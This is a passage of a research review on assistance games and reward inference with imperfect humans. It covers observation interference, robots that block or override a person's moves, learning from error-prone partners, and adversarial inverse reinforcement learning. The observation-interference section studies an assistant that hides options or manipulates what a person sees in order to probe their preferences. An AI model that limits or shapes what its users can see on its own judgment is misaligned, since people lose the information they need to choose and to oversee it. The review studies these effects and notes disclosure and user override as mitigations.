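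Peltola and colleagues addressed this by using a mixture of the two kinds of teacher. Milli and Dragan found that a mixture predicted people's actions much better than either model alone, but didn't make a robot more accurate at inferring rewards. They point out that predicting actions better doesn't guarantee inferring goals better. In their example, one model makes the recorded actions four times as likely as another does, but gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the worse predictor. This is because the robot also starts with the wrong probabilities for the goals, and the worse model's error partly cancels that mistake.

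A designer who tests models of a person only by how well they predict the person's actions can choose the wrong one. Milli and Dragan suggest making the robots themselves easier to teach.

### When the person can't see everything

In an assistance game, both players see the physical state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and gives each player private observations of the world. The person still knows θ, and both players still share the reward.

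This undoes most of the simplification. The imagined coordinator now needs more than a belief over θ and a visible state, and the modified Bellman update fails because the person may not know the physical state. Finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard, as it is for decentralized POMDPs. If the two sides tell each other everything they observe, the problem becomes a POMDP again. Solving it is then PSPACE-complete, which is probably easier.

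An assistant that shares the person's goals will sometimes show them as much as possible. Suppose it installs software on a remote computer where error messages are off by default, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a message, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. If the assistant first turns the messages on, the person runs the experiment only when it will work, and the pair earns 0.5 on average.

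But Emmons and colleagues also find three reasons for an assistant to limit what the person sees. They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given the person more information.

**The assistant knows something it can't say.** A person is choosing from a list of versions of a program, and the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. If only one of four versions is compatible, a person who picks at random succeeds 25% of the time. If the assistant can't send messages but can hide versions, it should hide the three incompatible ones.

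**The assistant is trying to learn what the person prefers.** Suppose someone is choosing between two computers that both specialize in ordinary processing. They care much more about whether a computer has fast graphics chips, but this choice doesn't show whether they want a graphics machine or an ordinary one, because both options are ordinary. An assistant that will later choose for them could make one computer look like a graphics machine and see which one they pick.

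**The person makes mistakes.** A person chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 points and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, and a short summary identifies only which setting is better. Under the softmax choice rule with β = 1, a person who reads the manual picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86 points. A person who reads the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4, picks it 98% of the time and averages 3.93 points.

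The first two reasons disappear if both sides can communicate freely. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in that case, at least one best pair of policies has the assistant hiding nothing and the person taking what they see at face value. But reading messages takes time, and people can misunderstand them. The third reason can remain even when neither side has private information, but it depends on the softmax rule, and the gain in the example is small.

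An assistant can also hide things from people without misleading them. If the person knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions, they learn more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues show that someone who knows the assistant's policy can always form well-calibrated beliefs, even if they are less certain. But ordinary users rarely know an assistant's policy, and someone who doesn't know about the filter might conclude that the missing versions no longer exist.

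Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice between five products, where the person knew one attribute of every product and the assistant knew the other attribute of some of them. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, so it was in effect making the choice. When the person chose more reliably, hiding too many products lost information that only the person had. These results come from simulated people, so they don't show how users would react to an assistant that filtered their options. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they hide something and let users override it.

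People can also misjudge what they do see. In an example from *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), someone who evaluates code overlooks a security hole, and their feedback then fits more than one reward function. If the system knows how the person interprets the code, it can sometimes still infer the right values. But the designer then has to model the person's misunderstandings as well as their goals.

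### When the person turns down good advice

Fern and colleagues assumed that people accept every useful offer from their helper. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), the robot instead estimates how willing each person is to follow its advice.

In the game, a person steers a robot across a frozen lake while avoiding holes and slippery squares. The person recognizes slippery squares 90% of the time in clear areas but only 40% of the time in fog, while the robot recognizes them 75% of the time everywhere. When the person chooses a move, the robot can carry it out, block it or replace it with its own, and it can explain why. The person can then accept the robot's decision or insist on their own move.

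In a first study, 30 people played with robots that all used the same fixed rule for when to step in. Teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most people liked this robot least. They preferred one that blocked a move and explained why, although the explanations didn't significantly improve the score. People might therefore stop using a robot that optimized only the score.

The adaptive robot treats the person's willingness to comply as a hidden part of the state, which makes its problem a POMDP. It works in three steps:

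1. It represents its uncertainty about the person's rate of compliance with beta distributions, which it can update simply by counting. If it starts by treating every rate as equally likely and the person accepts one of four interventions, its estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.33.
2. It simulates many possible continuations of the game. In each one, it draws a rate of compliance from its current belief to decide whether the simulated person goes along with it.
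3. It takes the action with the best average result, and updates its belief after seeing what the person does.

In a second study, 28 new people played two rounds with each of three robots, which were this adaptive robot, one that followed the fixed rule, and a version of the adaptive robot that tried to make them fail. Teams did significantly better with the adaptive robot than with the fixed rule (p < 0.001). Of the 25 people in the analysis, 68% liked the adaptive robot best and 20% preferred the fixed rule. Natarajan and colleagues report that the test on scores had enough statistical power, but the test on preferences did not.

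The comparison doesn't show how much estimating compliance helped by itself, because the adaptive robot also planned further ahead than the fixed rule. A version without the model of the person did worse than the full method, but only with simulated people. The robot also needs a simulator of the task, which may not exist outside a game.

A robot that tracks only how often a person complies also can't tell whether they refuse out of stubbornness or because they have better information. Outside the fog, the person usually sees better than the robot, so refusing may be the right decision.

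### Learning from a partner who makes mistakes

Natarajan and colleagues' robot knew the team's goal. If the goal is unknown too, a move that looks bad could mean that the person made a mistake or that they want something else.

The simplest case is a person who is more or less reliable than the robot assumes. Since β and the reward appear only as a product, this mistake is equivalent to rescaling the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Rescaling doesn't change which outcome the robot infers the person likes best, but it matters if the robot compares the inferred rewards with a known value, such as the penalty for asking a question.

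Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) infer the reward and β together in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*. Their algorithm fixes the scale of the reward by making its values add up to 1, so rescaling the reward can no longer cancel out a change in β.

More importantly, the learner can influence what it sees. In one test, a person moves a cart through a maze to collect three rewards whose locations the learner doesn't know. At each step, the learner can unlock two of the four doors around the cart. Before each round, it commits to a policy for unlocking doors, in effect designing a new maze, and the person sees this policy before responding.

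This helps because one maze may not be enough to tell two goals apart. If the only open path leads past both, the person's route doesn't show which one they want. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the person responds optimally and the learner can create any environment, there is one in which the learner can infer the reward function from the person's response, except for its scale and a constant. A learner with a limited choice of environments can still narrow the possibilities by trying several.

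Mistakes also make it harder to plan with the person. The learner may no longer have one policy that is best wherever the pair starts, as it would with a perfect partner. For example, suppose a person at a fork can take a good route worth 10 or a poor one worth 0, and chooses by the softmax rule with β = 0.2. They take the good route 88% of the time, so the fork is worth 8.8. If the learner raises the value of the poor route to 5, someone already on that route gains 5 points. But people at the fork now take the good route only 73% of the time, which lowers the fork's value to about 8.7. The learner therefore has to know where the person is likely to start, and standard planning methods, which find the best action for each state separately, are no longer exact.

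In simulations where β was 10 and the learner didn't know it, observing the partner in new mazes improved cooperation much more than observing it longer in the same maze. Kleine Büning and colleagues did not test this with people. The person also has to understand the learner's policy at the start of each round, which is hard if the policy covers hundreds of states.

### When the person wants something else

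All these repairs still assume that the two sides want the same thing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the opposite extreme, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In their example, the parameter θ is the intent of someone attacking a computer network, such as stealing payment details or shutting down machinery, and the network's defender doesn't know it.

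The attacker has a reason to hide θ, but hiding it means sometimes wasting the first move. Suppose both intents are equally likely, and each calls for a different first move. An attacker that always makes the right move for its intent reveals that intent immediately. If it makes the right move 80% of the time, the defender's belief in the true intent rises from 0.5 to 0.8 on seeing that move. An attacker that chooses between the two moves with equal probability reveals nothing, but it wastes its first move half the time.

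Much of the structure of an assistance game remains. Both sides see the physical state and all past actions, and θ is still the only private information and never changes, so the attacker knows everything the defender knows. Zhang and colleagues use earlier results on such games to avoid an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. The attacker needs to track only the physical state and a belief over θ. This belief updates as in Fern and colleagues' model, with the attacker's strategy in place of the person's policy.

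There is no longer a coordinator, since nobody can direct two opponents towards a common result. The solution is a Nash equilibrium. The defender would also need to know the attacker's strategy to update a belief over θ, but an opponent won't agree on one beforehand. A robot in an assistance game doesn't have this problem.

Zhang and colleagues solve this with an artificial game, in which the attacker chooses its own θ and gets a bonus that depends on the choice. The defender's best strategy in this game is also its best strategy in the real one. The defender keeps one number for each possible θ instead of a belief, and it can update these numbers using only the attacker's visible actions and the new state.

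Zhang and colleagues tested an approximate version on randomly generated networks with up to 64 states and 676 actions for each side. Attackers earned less against this defender than against one that had inferred their goals from past attacks and then treated those goals as fixed. Their explanation is that an attacker can mislead the defender for only so long before having to pursue its real goal.

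An equilibrium strategy also protects the defender from an opponent who reasons more deeply. The agents with a fixed nesting level that Alon and colleagues studied lacked this protection. But the strategy assumes that the two sides' interests are completely opposed, which is rare between a person and an assistant. Someone selling a damaged car through a pricing assistant wants more than the car is worth, but also wants the sale to go through. An assistant that treated the seller as an enemy would miss deals that were good for everyone. To avoid this, the assistant would need to consider several possible motives, as an interactive POMDP does, and solve a planning problem for each.

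### How could a system notice?

A system can choose among these repairs only if it can tell which assumption has failed. The most direct test is to compare its predictions with what the person does. If a learner predicts 100 answers with 90% confidence each, it should be right 90 times, give or take 3. If it is right only 75 times, the model is almost certainly wrong.

*Active Inference with People* (2026) recommends such checks for experiments that choose each question based on earlier answers. They are especially important there because the model also determines which data the system collects. A learner that has wrongly ruled out a goal may never ask the question that would expose the error. In one of the paper's two experiments, the check suggested that the model was slightly underconfident. However, a failed check can't show whether the problem is in the model of the person or in any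 approximations in the calculation, because it tests both together.

Some wrong models can be detected because they fit the behaviour poorly. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates drivers who don't notice everything on the road, then fits a standard model that assumes they do. The fit could adjust the driver's reliability, patience and rate of random choices, and add invented rewards, but the best version still missed several key features of the drivers' behaviour.

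In other cases, the wrong model fits perfectly, because a different goal combined with a different way of planning can produce the same behaviour. Checking predictions would not help here, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work showing that preferring the simplest combination isn't enough either. The paper proposes watching people do tasks whose rewards are already known, and learning from these how goals translate into behaviour. For example, an assistant could give a new user a few practice rounds with a target word that the assistant already knows. This takes the user's time, and it works only if people behave the same way when the goal is their own.

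The data may also be incomplete. A doctor may change a treatment because a patient looks pale, a detail missing from the record, and a system that learns from the record may then infer that the doctor has strange priorities. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates how much such information could be missing, and tests it on simulated navigation and cancer treatment and on real intensive care data. The algorithm doesn't identify the missing information, so someone still has to find out what the doctor saw.

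Several different failed assumptions can explain the same behaviour. If a user keeps rejecting an assistant's suggestions, they may have a different goal from the one it assumes, know something it doesn't, have lost trust in it or be careless. Observing more rejections may not show which explanation is right, but changing the situation can. The assistant could show the user the information behind a suggestion. If they then accept it, they probably lacked that information. If they still refuse, it could ask what they know that it doesn't. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) also uses questions to the user when the person and the AI system have different models of the task. A question takes the user's time, and the answer helps only if the system's list of explanations includes the right one.
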